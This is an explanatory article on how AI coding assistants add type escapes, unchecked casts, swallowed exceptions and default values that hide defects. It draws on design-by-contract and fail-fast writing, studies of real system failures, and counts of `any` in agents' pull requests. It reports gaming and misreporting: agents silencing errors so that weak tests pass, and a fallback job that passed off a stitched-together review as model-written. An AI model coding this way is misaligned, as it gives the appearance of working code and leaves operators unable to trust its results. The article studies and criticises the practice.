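# Defensive and hedged code from AI coding assistants: unchecked casts, swallowed errors and what they hide

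## What types, exceptions and defensive checks are for

AI coding assistants, the language models that programmers use to write or change code, often add protection against errors, such as tests for missing values, handlers that catch every error, default values for missing data, and instructions that suppress compiler warnings. Some of this protection guards against real dangers. Hedged code is protection that addresses no identified failure or conceals one. Its characteristic harm is the silent failure, in which a program gives a wrong or missing result without any error that a caller or operator would notice.

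Take an online shop that keeps a table, `RATES`, with a shipping price per kilogram for each country. In the language Python, a function that works out the charge for an order can be two lines long:

```python
def shipping_cost(order):
    return RATES[order["country"]] * order["weight_kg"]
```

Suppose the table lists Britain as "GB" and an order arrives marked "UK". Python finds no such entry, stops the program and prints `KeyError: 'UK'`, along with the line where the lookup failed. Here is the same function with protection added:

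```python
def shipping_cost(order):
    try:
        return RATES[order["country"]] * order["weight_kg"]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

Python now runs the line under `try`. If that line raises almost any error, Python runs the line under `except`, so the British order ships free.

The second version returns zero for a malformed order, which is also what the shop charges during a free-shipping offer, so the rest of the program cannot tell a malformed order from one with free shipping. It looks safer than the first version because a malformed order no longer crashes the program, and the handler shows that its writer thought about failure. A test that feeds in a malformed order and checks only that the program doesn't crash will pass.

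### Types, and why a programmer may switch them off

A type describes a kind of value and what a program may do with it. A static type checker looks for type errors in code without running it. The TypeScript site's guide for new programmers gives the example of an object with a `width` and a `height`, and a line that multiplies `width` by `heigth`. JavaScript treats the misspelled property as undefined, computes "not a number" and keeps running. TypeScript adds types to JavaScript, and its checker reports that `heigth` does not exist and suggests the right spelling.

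When a type checker accepts a program, it has established that every operation fits the types involved, assuming the types the programmer declared are true. A type system is sound if this is guaranteed to hold for the actual values at run time. Even a sound checker guarantees only a value's type, not that the value is correct. Both versions of `shipping_cost` return a number, and 0 is a valid number even when it is the wrong cost.

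TypeScript is deliberately unsound. Its designers wanted it to support all existing JavaScript, and according to TypeScript's *Soundness* they favoured simplicity and usability when these conflicted with guarantees. The compiler follows the principle, stated in TypeScript's *The Basics*, that "much of the time, you will know better than TypeScript." A team that moves a working JavaScript program to TypeScript may see hundreds of type errors in code that has run for years, but the compiler will still produce a runnable program unless the team sets an option to forbid it.

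Python is dynamically typed, which means that it checks values as operations run. Type annotations were added later as an option, and the proposal that defined them states that they are not intended to become mandatory, even by convention. Python's *Type system concepts* calls this gradual typing. A programmer can annotate one function and not the next, and the special type `Any` marks whatever remains unknown. Under a guideline called the gradual guarantee, removing annotations should not produce new type errors. This lets a team add types to an old program piece by piece, but it also lets a programmer loosen types to remove an error message with little risk of causing another.

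A type escape is any construct that stops the type checker from checking a value. In TypeScript, the type `any` turns off checking for a value and for every property read from it. In Python, the comment `# type: ignore` silences the errors on its line or, at the top of a file, in the whole file. An unchecked cast is narrower. It makes the checker treat a value as a given type, and it exists because programmers sometimes know more about a value than the checker can determine. TypeScript's *Everyday Types* gives the example of looking up a page element by its name. The checker can determine only that the result is some kind of element, but whoever wrote the page knows that it is a drawing canvas and can add `as HTMLCanvasElement`. TypeScript rejects a cast between plainly unrelated types, such as from text to a number, but programmers can get around that rule by casting to `any` or `unknown`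 first and then to the type they want.

A TypeScript cast does nothing at run time. Browsers run JavaScript, so the TypeScript compiler checks the types and then erases them. If the cast was false, the program does not throw an exception or replace the bad value with an empty one. In *Start using TypeScript*, Copes gives the example of a port number, which a program reads from its environment as text. The code casts the text to a number and the checker accepts it, but when the program adds 1 to 3000 it gets 30001, because JavaScript joins the two values as text.

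Python's `cast()` also returns a value without checking or converting it, as Python's *Type checker directives* specifies. But Python still checks the next operation, so adding 1 to the text "3000" raises an error immediately. A false cast therefore tends to surface sooner in Python than in TypeScript, at least when the wrong type doesn't support the next operation.

### Exceptions and their handlers

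An exception is an event that interrupts the normal flow of a program, usually because an operation failed. Suppose that `handle_order` called `checkout_total`, which called `shipping_cost`. These unfinished calls form the call stack. When the lookup of "UK" fails, Python creates an object that records the type of error. It then looks for a handler that matches that type, starting in the function where the error occurred and working back through the callers. Dev.java's *What Is an Exception?*, part of the official Java tutorial, describes the same search in Java. If no handler matches, the program stops, and Python prints the error with the chain of calls that led to it.

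Passing an exception up the call stack is useful because the function at the bottom rarely has enough information to handle it. `shipping_cost` has only a country code and a weight, while `handle_order` can ask the customer for a corrected address or set the order aside for a clerk.

Python's *Errors and Exceptions* recommends naming the exact types of exception the programmer intends to handle and letting unexpected ones propagate. `except Exception` catches nearly everything, and the guide describes the usual pattern as logging the error and then raising it again so that a caller can handle it. Java's tutorial separates conditions a good program should anticipate from those that reveal a bug. If a user types the name of a nonexistent file, the program should catch the exception and ask again. If a logic error passes an empty value to the code that opens the file, the program could catch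 that exception too, but the tutorial recommends fixing the bug instead.

Bertrand Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, gave the strictest account. Meyer, the designer of the language Eiffel, treated every routine (a function, roughly) as the implementation of a specification. The routine fails when it cannot deliver what the specification promises. An exception is a lesser event: one strategy for delivering has not worked, and there may be another. Meyer allowed a handler only three responses:

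- Resumption: put the data back into a consistent state and try again, perhaps with a different strategy. Meyer's example asks a user for a whole number up to five times.
- Organized panic: put the data back into a consistent state, give up, and report the failure to the caller.
- False alarm: carry on, because the signal was harmless. This is rare, and arises only with signals from the hardware or the operating system, such as the notice that a user has resized a window.

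The list does not include returning a made-up value as if nothing had gone wrong, but Meyer found this in a textbook on the language Ada. When its square-root routine was given a negative number, the handler printed a message and returned to the caller without reporting the failure. Meyer called such examples "hair-raising" and pointed out that a typical use of square roots in Ada was computing the path of a missile. The routine, published decades before language models wrote any code, swallows an exception, meaning that its handler catches the exception but neither deals with it nor passes it on.

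### Preconditions, invariants and trust boundaries

Meyer compared a routine's specification to an agreement with a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each obligation benefits the other party. If the package is too heavy or too large, the courier owes the client nothing.

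In software, the client's half is the precondition, a requirement that every call must meet. For `shipping_cost`, it might be that the order's country appears in the table. The supplier's half is the postcondition, which is what the routine guarantees in return. The bug is in the caller if the precondition is broken, and in the routine if the postcondition is broken.

An invariant is a condition that stays true across many calls. Meyer defines invariants for classes: every object of a class must satisfy the class's invariant when it is created and after each public operation, but not necessarily during one. For example, if a bank account object stores its balance, the balance must match the recorded deposits and withdrawals. Programmers also use the word more loosely for any fact that the surrounding code relies on.

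None of this constrains data from outside the program. A customer can type anything into a form and another company's server can send back anything, so a program has to test such data before relying on it. The place where data enters from a source the program does not control is called a trust boundary. In *defensive programming*, a message to the mailing list for the Erlang language, Joe Armstrong (2003), who helped create the language, gave human interfaces and places where a program in another language supplies the data as two examples of where to check untrusted input.

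### Defensive programming and fail fast

Programmers have argued for decades about how much checking belongs on the inner side of that boundary. The older textbook answer is defensive programming, in which each part of a program should expect bad input and survive it, whoever the caller is. In Meyer's account of the doctrine, programmers should include as many checks as possible, even ones the callers have already made, because a check that does not help at least does no harm. Routines should also be as general as possible, because one that works only under certain conditions is dangerous if a caller ignores them. Meyer opposed the doctrine, but its reasoning has some force, because callers do make mistakes and the person who changes the calling code next year may never have read the routine.

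Meyer replied that redundant checks do harm. They are more software, so they add complexity and can themselves go wrong, which then seems to create a need for more checks. Meyer described programs in which one could hardly find "the islands of useful processing in oceans of error-checking code." Under design by contract, a condition belongs either in the precondition, where the caller must guarantee it, or in an `if` inside the routine, which then handles it, but never in both.

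Guaranteeing a condition does not always require testing for it, since an earlier step may already have made it true. If every caller would handle the abnormal case the same way, Meyer would move the handling into the routine. If the right handling differs between callers, the routine lacks the context to choose. For example, the code for a general-purpose stack, a pile from which a program takes the top item, contains no information about what an empty pile means in the program using it. Meyer also conceded that in a language with no way to state contracts, defensive programming "may be the only reasonable approach."

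A written contract has no effect on a running program unless the program checks it. Eiffel's compiler let developers choose which conditions to check at run time. The default was to check preconditions, and a violation raised an exception. Here design by contract overlaps with fail fast, the practice of stopping with a clear error as soon as an assumption turns out to be false. *Background on “fail fast”* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, traces the term to Jim Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), a report for Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers. Gray wanted each software module either to work correctly or to "detect the fault, signal failure and stop operating."

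Stopping a faulty process was meant to help keep the whole system running. Gray observed that faults in production software are often transient, so a second process, paired with the first, could take over and succeed. The Erlang tradition divides the work in the same way. Under the programming rules of LFE, a Lisp dialect for the Erlang system, a process should report an error and crash as soon as possible, and a different process should handle the error. In *When to catch* (2011), Armstrong gave the rule that a program should crash if the alternative is to return a false answer. The rule was prompted by some old code in which a function that should have returned a whole number responded to unfamiliar input by printing that it did not know what to do and then returning the word "ok".

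Jim Shore, in *Fail Fast*, applied the idea to everyday programming and warned that software which automatically works around errors ends up "failing in mysterious ways later on." A reader named Dave Kipfer objected that a user who had left several entries out of a settings file would learn of each one only after fixing the one before. Shore (2005), in *Fail Fast and User Interaction*, accepted the point for files that users edit. He said the program should scan the file and report every problem at once, but keep the fail-fast checks behind the scanner in case the scanner has bugs.

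A fail-fast program may thus contain plenty of checks. It differs from `shipping_cost` with its `return 0` in what happens after a check fails.

### How a coding agent meets an error

A coding agent is an assistant that also runs commands and edits files by itself. It reads the task and the relevant files, then loops through editing the code, running something (the type checker, the tests or the program itself) and reading the output, until the commands finish without errors or it reaches a limit on time or cost. Type errors and exceptions are therefore much of the information an agent works from, as they are for a human programmer. If a test sends an order marked "UK" through the first `shipping_cost`, the agent reads a `KeyError`. It can add the missing code to the table or wrap the lookup in a broad catch. If the test checks only that the function returns a number, either edit ends the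 loop.

Static analysis examines code without running it. Type checking is one form, and linting is another. Linters search for patterns that a team has decided to discourage, such as an empty exception handler. Many of these patterns are code smells, which are features that often accompany a deeper design problem but aren't errors in themselves. An empty handler may be deliberate and harmless, so a linter's warning is a reason to inspect the code, and the number of warnings can differ from the number of bugs.

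## How casts, catches and default values hide a defect

A coding agent can usually silence a type error or an exception with one line. There are only a few kinds of these lines, and programmers were writing them long before language models did. Some stop the type checker from checking a value before the program runs, and others replace an error with an ordinary value while it runs. Either way, the defect stays in the program and surfaces later in a different place, if at all.

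### Type escapes

The type `any` has the widest reach. Suppose a settings file stores the number of delivery attempts under the name `retries`, and a programmer misspells it:

```ts
const config: any = JSON.parse(text);
const attempts: number = config.retires;
let sent = false;
for (let i = 0; i < attempts && !sent; i++) sent = trySend(message);
```

JavaScript returns `undefined` for the missing property. The comparison `0 < undefined` is false, so the loop never starts and the code never sends the message. Nobody notices the failure until a recipient asks where the message is.

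TypeScript also lets the programmer assign an `any` value, or anything read from one, to a variable of any type. The second line does this, and from there on TypeScript treats `attempts` as a number. Nothing in the later code marks it as doubtful, so a single `any` can leave a lot of code unchecked that has no `any` in it. *Dynamically typed code*, in the manual for the widely used Python type checker mypy, has a shorter example. A variable that mypy has inferred to be an integer is given the text `'x'` through an `Any`, and mypy then accepts a line that adds 1 to it. Often nobody wrote the `Any`, because mypy assumes it for parameters without annotations, for the contents of a plain `list`, and for libraries it has no type information about. The TypeScript lint rule *no-unsafe-assignment*, from typescript-eslint, exists because such assignments are hard to spot, particularly when the value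 comes from an external library.

Both languages have a stricter alternative, `unknown` in TypeScript and `object` in Python. A variable of that type can hold anything, but the checker allows only operations that are valid for every value, so the programmer has to test the value before doing much with it.

A cast written `as T` can be harmless. If it makes a type broader, the checker merely has less to go on. typescript-eslint's *no-unsafe-type-assertion* forbids only casts that narrow a type, such as this one:

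```ts
const draft: Partial<Signup> = readForm();   // any field may be missing
saveSignup(draft as Signup);
```

`saveSignup` requires a complete form, so TypeScript would reject the call without the cast. The cast lets through a form from a customer who skipped the consent box. If `saveSignup` stores the form as JSON, a common text format for data, JavaScript leaves out undefined properties, and the database holds a record with no consent field. The missing field may do no harm until another program looks for it months later.

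The double cast `as unknown as T` gets past even the rule against casts between unrelated types:

```ts
const due = invoice.due as unknown as Date;   // really text: "2026-03-01"
if (due < new Date()) sendReminder(invoice);
```

To compare a string with a date, JavaScript converts both to numbers. "2026-03-01" doesn't convert to a number, so the comparison is false for every invoice, however old. The company sends no reminders and eventually notices the unpaid bills.

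The non-null operator `!` is a cast that removes `null` and `undefined` from a type:

```ts
const customer = customers.find(c => c.id === order.customerId)!;
report.push(customer);
```

`find` returns `undefined` if no customer matches, and the code adds it to the list. That night, another job crashes when it tries to read `customer.name` from that entry. The crash is easy to notice, but the stack trace points to the nightly job, so someone has to trace the error back to the lookup.

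In Python a false `cast` may cause a crash at the next operation, as when the example program in *Python type hints* (2021) tries to put a whole number into capitals. No crash follows if the wrong type happens to support the operation:

```python
pairs = cast(int, form["pairs"])   # the form supplies "3"
shoes = pairs * 2                  # "33"
```

In Python, multiplying text by a number repeats the text. If an order for three pairs of shoes stores the quantity as the text "3", multiplying it by two to count the shoes gives "33" instead of 6. The packing slip then shows the wrong number, with no visible sign of an error.

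Suppression comments attach to a line of code, so they also apply to whatever that line becomes later:

```ts
// @ts-ignore: the library's types are out of date
refund(order.id, amount);
```

A year later a colleague adds a required third argument for the currency. The compiler reports every call that lacks it except this one, so these refunds go out with an undefined currency. typescript-eslint's *prefer-ts-expect-error* warns of this danger because programmers can easily forget to remove a `@ts-ignore` after fixing the original error. It recommends `@ts-expect-error`, which produces an error when there is nothing to suppress. This exposes forgotten comments, but the comment can still suppress a second error while the first remains. A programmer can limit Python's `# type: ignore` to one error code, named in brackets, but Python's typing specification lets checkers disregard the error code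 and suppress every error on the line.

### Handlers and default values

The mildest form of error hiding is a broad catch that records a warning:

```python
try:
    email_receipt(order)
except Exception as e:
    logger.warning("receipt not sent: %s", e)
```

This is a sensible way to handle a brief mail server outage, because a sale shouldn't fail over a receipt. But if someone misspells a field name inside `email_receipt`, every receipt fails, and each failure logs the same warning that an outage would. People discover the fault when a customer asks for a receipt or an operator reads the log.

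Logging an error helps people who already know that something is wrong, but it is much less likely to alert anyone, because operators have so many messages to read. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied failures of large data systems and found that 76% of those in their full sample had printed an explicit error message. But when they reproduced 73 failures with as little workload as possible, the median failure still came with 824 log messages.

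Catching an error and returning a default removes even the warning. *Swallowed Exceptions*, an entry in an online catalogue of faults in AI-written code, discusses a start-up routine for an AI agent that can keep a memory between sessions. In shortened form:

```python
try:
    return Memory.from_config(config_path)
except Exception:
    return None   # memory is optional
```

The comment is true, and `None` is the right result for a user who never set up a memory. A user who did set one up also gets `None` if the settings file is corrupt, a library is missing or a programmer has renamed something inside `from_config`. In those cases the agent runs without its memory, and the user finds out when it fails to recall something.

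Some catches that return a default lose no information. A function that checks whether a string is a whole number can try to convert it, catch the `ValueError` that Python raises if the conversion fails, and return `False`. The exception here means only that the string is not a whole number, which is also what `False` means.

Python's `getattr` looks up a field by name and can return a default if the field is missing. It makes sense for objects that may or may not have the field. Hedged code uses it on fields that always exist:

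```python
discount = getattr(customer, "discount", 0)
total = price * (1 - discount)
```

If a colleague renamed the field to `discount_rate`, every plain use of `customer.discount` would raise an exception the first time it ran, and a type checker would list those uses beforehand. But `getattr` takes the field name as a string, which the type checker does not compare with the fields of the class. When the code runs, `getattr` doesn't find the old name and returns the default value, so every customer pays full price.

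The related function `hasattr`, which tests whether a field exists, can give a false answer even when nobody has renamed anything. In Dim (2016), in *AtributeError inside __get__*, a message to a Python mailing list, the field is a property, which means that Python runs a function to compute it:

```python
class X:
    @property
    def y(self):
        return self.nonexisting
```

`hasattr(X(), "y")` returns `False` if `y` is a property whose function has a bug that raises an `AttributeError`. Python runs the function to look up `y`, and `hasattr` handles the error as if `y` did not exist. A program that checks `hasattr` before using `y` will then skip the code that uses it, and the programmer may never see the bug.

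Dictionary defaults work in the same way:

```python
timeout = settings.get("time_out", 30)   # the file says "timeout"
in_stock = stock.get(product_code, 0)
```

If a program uses a default timeout of 30 seconds when it can't find the setting, an operator can change the timeout to 5 seconds and the program will go on waiting for 30. If it uses a default stock count of zero, a mistyped product code looks like a product that has sold out. Both defaults are guesses. In a program that counts words, the default in `counts.get(word, 0) + 1` is correct because a word that has not yet appeared has a count of zero.

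In TypeScript the usual pair is `?.` and `??`. The operator `?.` gives `undefined` if the object to its left is null or undefined, where a plain dot would raise an error, and `??` replaces a null or undefined result with a default:

```ts
const city = order?.customer?.address?.city ?? "";
printLabel(name, street, city);
```

The order, customer, address or city may be missing. In each case, the code produces a label with a blank where the city should be, and the error goes unnoticed until the label reaches the post office.

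### How one renamed field makes every customer a free customer

Casts and defaults do the most damage together. Here a program asks an accounts service which plan a customer pays for:

```ts
type User = { id: string; plan: "free" | "pro" };

const user = (await response.json()) as User;
const plan = user?.plan ?? "free";
```

The service has been replying with `{"id": "u17", "plan": "pro"}`. Its maintainers rename `plan` to `tier`, so it now replies with `{"id": "u17", "tier": "pro"}`, but nobody updates the program above.

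The program turns the next reply into an object that has a `tier` but no `plan`. The cast has no effect at run time, so it doesn't catch the mismatch. The object exists, so `?.` reads the missing property and gets `undefined`, which `??` replaces with "free". This happens for every customer.

The compiler reports nothing because it never examines a reply. It only checks the code against the type `User`, in which every user still has a plan. Microsoft (2026) turned strict mode on by default in TypeScript 6.0, which adds stronger checks for null and undefined, but these lines pass those checks too.

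The tests pass because they don't use the real service. A typical test supplies a fixed reply, `{ id: "u17", plan: "pro" }`, which its author copied from the service before the rename. Another test may check that a user without a plan comes out as "free". It also passes, and it would fail if anyone removed the default.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a real case of this kind in a personal assistant that runs on language models. A function looked for a file in three places, and in production the file was in none of them. The tests passed because their file layout was based on the same wrong assumption. The assistant ran in fallback mode for five days. It printed a line announcing the fallback, but nobody read it.

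The account program doesn't even print that, because the service answered successfully and no exception occurred. The fault surfaces when paying customers complain that their features are locked. If the program also saves `plan` to its own database, by then it has overwritten its record of who was on the paid plan.

If the programmer had kept the cast but left out the default, `plan` would be `undefined` after the rename, and a line such as `plan.toUpperCase()` in the page header would crash on the first request. Someone would then look at the reply and see that the cast was false. The crash isn't certain, since a line such as `if (plan === "pro")` would treat `undefined` as "not pro" and lock the features anyway. But with the default in place, `undefined` never reaches either line.

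Suppose the programmer had kept the default but left out the cast and given the reply the type `unknown`. The compiler would reject `user?.plan` until the code had tested what the reply contained. A test that required `plan` to be "free" or "pro" would fail on the first new reply, before the default could turn it into a free account. The cast lets the code compile without that test, and the default then prevents the crash that might have exposed the incorrect cast.

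Linters can't easily detect this problem because they rely on the declared types. Biome's *noUnnecessaryConditions* reports `?.` and `??` when the type doesn't allow the value to be missing. `User` declares `plan` as always present, so the linter would report the default as unnecessary, even though it now runs for every customer. typescript-eslint documents this limit for its *no-unnecessary-condition* rule, which can be wrong wherever the types don't match what happens at run time.

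### How much a zero can hide

Like the `return 0` in `shipping_cost`, a default that is also a legitimate answer hides failures, and a small calculation shows how many. Take a price lookup that returns 0 if anything goes wrong:

```python
def price(product):
    try:
        return fetch_price(product)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

Suppose that 1% of prices really are 0, because the shop gives out free samples, and that 0.5% of calls fail, whatever the product. In a million calls:

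- 5,000 calls fail and return 0.
- 995,000 calls succeed. Of these, 1% return a true price of 0, which makes 9,950.
- The callers receive 14,950 zeros, and 5,000 of them, or 33%, are faults.

If *f* is the share of calls that fail and *z* is the share of prices that really are 0, the share of zeros that are faults is *f* / (*f* + *z*(1 − *f*)). With *f* = 0.005 and *z* = 0.01, about 33% of the zeros are faults. If free products were ten times rarer, 83% would be. If the shop had no free products, a caller could safely treat every zero as a fault.

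A caller that has only the number can't tell a fault from a free sample, so it has to treat all zeros alike. Of the 5,000 failed calls, 1% were for free samples, so a caller that accepts zeros gives away 4,950 products that have a price. If it rejects them, it refuses all 10,000 orders for free samples. The lookup function had the information to tell the two apart when the call failed, but `return 0` discarded it.

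Someone watching the average price would be unlikely to notice the failures. They lower it by only 0.5%, from £20 to £19.90 for example, and an ordinary change in what people buy could easily move it further. Counting the zeros would work better, because they rise by almost half, from 10,000 to 14,950, but someone would have to think of counting them and have a count from before the failures began. The default hides failures best when they are rare, since a complete outage of the price service would set every price to zero and be obvious within minutes.

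Returning `None` would keep the two cases apart, and in Python a caller that multiplied `None` by a quantity would get an exception. But a single caller that writes `price(product) or 0` would merge them again.

### Guards that can never fire

Defensive checks can also do harm when nothing goes wrong, as Meyer argued. A guard that tests for something impossible never changes what the program does, so it looks free. This one is a simplified version of an example from typescript-eslint:

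```ts
function head(items: string[]) {
  if (items) return items[0].toUpperCase();
}
```

`items` is typed as a list, and in JavaScript even an empty list counts as true, so the condition always holds. But the test will make someone reading the function suppose that `items` is sometimes missing. The next programmer to write a function that passes a list to `head` may allow for a missing list there too.

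The guard also changes the function's return type. TypeScript doesn't assume that the condition always holds, so it infers that `head` returns either a string or `undefined`. In strict mode, every caller must then handle an `undefined` that the guard never produces, and the quick fix is another guard, a `!` or a `?? ""`. If a caller returns the result unchanged, its own callers have to handle the `undefined` too.

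A test can reach the branch for a missing list only by using a cast to supply a value that the types forbid. A function with three such guards appears to have eight combinations of outcomes, but only one can occur. Another linter, Oxc, has a version of the same rule, *typescript/no-unnecessary-condition*, and its documentation adds that conditions which never vary can hide logic errors. `head` has such an error. If the list is empty, it passes the `if (items)` check, `items[0]` is `undefined` and the program crashes. The useful test would have been `if (items.length)`, but a reviewer who sees a guard on that line may well assume that it covers the empty list.

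There is a good case against deleting a guard just because the condition it checks for looks impossible. The types may be wrong. By default, TypeScript assumes that reading from a list always yields a value, so the lint rule reports a check on `array[0]` as unnecessary even though the list may be empty. Programmers can be wrong too. Yuan and colleagues found an empty handler in HBase, a large database system, with the comment "Will never happen". It surrounded a call that built a time range from a timestamp and the timestamp plus one. For the largest possible timestamp, adding one overflows to a negative number. The range then ends before it begins, and the call raises an exception. Swallowing that exception could have lost data. Yuan and colleagues concluded that code should handle even exceptions that programmers believe are impossible, since they may be mistaken or later changes may make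 those exceptions possible.

That is a reason to check for impossible cases, but not to continue silently when one occurs. A check that stops with the message "time range ends before it begins" also takes one line. It shows the next programmer what is supposed to be true, and the function's return type doesn't have to allow for a missing value.

### What mishandled errors have cost real systems

The best measurement of how many real failures involve mishandled errors comes from code that people wrote before coding assistants existed. Yuan and colleagues randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported since 2010 in five systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or lost their data. In 44 of the 48, or 92%, the software had signalled an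 error that need not have been fatal and then mishandled it. The same was true of 25% of the other 150 failures.

In all but one case the developers had checked for the error. What they had written to deal with it was wrong:

| What was wrong with the handling | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% |
| It caught too many kinds of error and shut the system down | 8% |
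| It contained a "TODO" comment | 2% |
| It had a system-specific fault that any test reaching the handler would have exposed | 23% |
| It had a more complex fault | 34% |

One of the failures in the first row closely matches the broad catch with a logged message. When a table in HBase grows too large, the system splits it by removing the record of the old part and creating new ones. During one split, an unreliable file system caused an exception. The handler logged "split failed" and continued. HBase had already removed the old record but had not created the new ones, so the data was lost. The developers fixed this by making the handler retry the split.

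The second row shows why failing fast should not mean stopping on every error. In HDFS, which stores files across many machines, each storage machine registers with a central one. The developers meant a storage machine to shut down if it was running an incompatible version, but their code caught every kind of error. A brief glitch in the central machine then shut down all the storage machines. The handler treated a glitch and a wrong version the same way, just as `price` returns the same value for a fault and a free sample.

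Yuan and colleagues built a tool, Aspirator, that checks for the patterns in the first three rows, and ran it on nine systems with 36,745 exception handlers in total. It found 121 bugs and 379 bad practices, and gave 115 false alarms. Of the 171 cases they reported, developers had confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. One developer who disagreed wrote, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception". The tool also found five empty handlers in its own source code, which Yuan and colleagues admitted were "put there only so that the code would compile". Java won't compile a program that neither catches nor declares certain exceptions. An empty handler is the quickest way to meet this requirement, and programmers were using it well before language models wrote code for them.

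Cassandra had the fewest bugs per handler, and its developers mostly passed exceptions up to the top-level callers. Only 2 of its 40 sampled failures were catastrophic, compared with 21 of 41 for HBase. This is consistent with the argument for passing errors upwards, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

Bad error handling was involved in 92% of the catastrophes, though the share of bad handlers that cause one must be tiny. The sample also includes only failures that users noticed and reported, so it could not have included a free-accounts bug that nobody complained about. Only 44 of the 198 failures were incorrect results, and just one of those was catastrophic.

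Wu's case report addresses silent failure more directly, but it covers only one system. That system, an assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, had 4,286 unit tests and an audit of 827 checks on facts that were supposed to hold at all times. Wu built and operated it with Anthropic's model Claude, which also helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper. Between April and June 2026 they documented 22 incidents in which the system failed but no automatic indicator showed a problem. No independent reviewer classified the incidents, and it is impossible to separate Claude's coding habits from Wu's in this case. But the mechanisms are specific enough to check against the idioms above.

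The audit itself was one of the failures. A check that crashed before reaching a result had the status "error", but the function that summarised the audit counted only results with the status "fail". The audit therefore reported that all invariants held, although the crashed checks had established nothing.

In another incident, an automated tool added a validation step to eight jobs but left out a line the step needed to run. Python raised a `NameError` in all eight, but each job had a guard that skipped the step if it raised an error, so the jobs carried on without validation. A weekly review job had a fallback that assembled leftover headings into something resembling a review when the language model didn't respond. The job then recorded in its status file that the model had written the review. The result was plausible enough to pass as a real review for weeks.

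Sometimes an error did reach Wu, but without its cause. For two days an evening summary failed with "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", a general message for a problem with an upstream server. It failed because earlier jobs had used up the day's free allowance at a backup provider. The provider's reply included this reason, but one component wrapped the reply in a more general error, the next did not read the details, and the last passed on only a code and a phrase.

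A person caught about 70% of the incidents by reading the assistant's output and thinking that something looked wrong. An unusually attentive operator may account for much of that share. The tests were bound to catch few incidents, since a failure they caught would not have counted as silent. The longest that any incident went unnoticed was 60 days.

A bug like the account-plan one was later found in the audit itself. The program that ran the checks read each check's code from a particular field, but 67 checks stored their code in a field with a different name. For those checks, the program found nothing, ran empty code, and recorded a pass because empty code raises no error. This went on for months. Wu had adopted a rule that every new check must be shown to fail when someone deliberately breaks the thing it protects, and the empty checks were discovered when a new check did not fail.

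## What studies of public repositories have counted

People also write false casts and empty handlers, so a few examples in AI-written code are weak evidence that assistants have a particular habit. To show that they do, researchers have to count these lines and compare the result with what people write. They can do this on GitHub, the largest host of public code, because it keeps every project's history as a series of saved changes, called commits. A contributor who wants a project to adopt some commits usually opens a pull request, which the project's maintainers can discuss and then merge or close.

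Agents often label their work, some by opening pull requests from their own account and others by adding a line to the commit message that names the agent as co-author. Researchers collect these labelled changes and count how often a pattern appears in the added lines. Several of these studies use AIDev, the dataset from *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). The part they use contains 33,596 pull requests from five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) and several thousand from people. The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they come from much older models than programmers use at the end of 2026.

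### The type `any` in TypeScript changes

The most direct count of type escapes comes from Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*. They filtered the AIDev dataset in two passes to find pull requests that dealt with types in TypeScript. First, a pattern search found requests that changed TypeScript files and seemed to involve types. Then the language model GPT-4o classified each remaining request, and a second GPT-4o agent checked the classification. This left 545 requests from agents and 269 from people.

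The agents' requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, and the human ones 0.24 times. A gap this large would very rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.0000002). The agents' average is nine times the human one, which Lee and colleagues describe as agents being nine times more likely to introduce `any`. But the averages don't establish that likelihood, because they don't show how many requests added `any` at least once.

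The effect size they report, Cohen's *d* of 0.32, gives a better idea of this. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation *s*, which measures how much individual requests vary:

*d* = (2.16 − 0.24) / *s* = 0.32, so *s* ≈ 6

Because a request can't add fewer than zero `any`s, an average of about 2 with a standard deviation of about 6 means that a few requests added a great many and most added few or none. If one request in ten had added 21 and the other nine had added none, the average would be 2.1 and the standard deviation 6.3. The real distribution may be less lopsided, but the difference between a typical agent request and a typical human one is probably much smaller than the ninefold difference between the averages. By the usual convention, a *d* below 0.5 is a small effect. The human average is also based on only about 65 uses of `any` across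 all 269 requests.

A change that adds 500 lines has more room for `any` than one that adds 50, and Lee and colleagues report no adjustment for size. Another study of agents' code, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), shows the standard way to make one. Its statistical model of linter findings includes the number of changed lines in each commit, roughly like this:

log(expected findings) = log(changed lines) + effect of authorship + effect of the project

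Subtracting log(changed lines) from both sides leaves the logarithm of findings per line on the left. The effect of authorship is then an effect on that rate, so a long commit doesn't look worse just for being long.

Agents' changes tend to be longer than people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that the median change in AIDev was 52 lines for people, between 61 and 96 for four of the agents, and 495 for Claude Code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports a similar gap for OpenHands, an agent outside AIDev. In a small sample, its commits added a median of 52 lines, against 28 for human commits in the same projects. Only Claude Code's difference comes near a factor of nine. But a few very large pull requests can raise an average sharply while barely changing the median.

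*To Type or Not to Type?* (Bogner and Merkel, 2022) counted `any` in 305 TypeScript applications and found an average of one for every 100 lines. The projects all began between 2012 and mid-2021, so people wrote most or all of the code. At that density, an agent's request would contain 2.16 `any`s if it added about 210 lines of TypeScript, and a person's would contain 0.24 if it added about 23. If those were the true average lengths, agents and people would be using `any` at the same rate. An average of 210 lines is plausible for agents, since their largest requests pull it up, but 23 looks too short for people, whose median in Kraishan's wider sample was 52. Size probably explains part of the gap but not all of it.

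The agents also differed from one another:

| Author | `any` added for each `any` removed | Distinct type features per request | Median changed lines, all AIDev requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 2.46 | 5.96 | 96 |
| OpenAI Codex | 2.34 | 5.50 | 63 |
| Devin | between 1 and 2.34 | 5.79 | 61 |
| Claude Code | between 1 and 2.34 | 6.74 | 495 |
| GitHub Copilot | below 1 | 5.57 | 76 |
| People | not reported | 2.66 | 52 |

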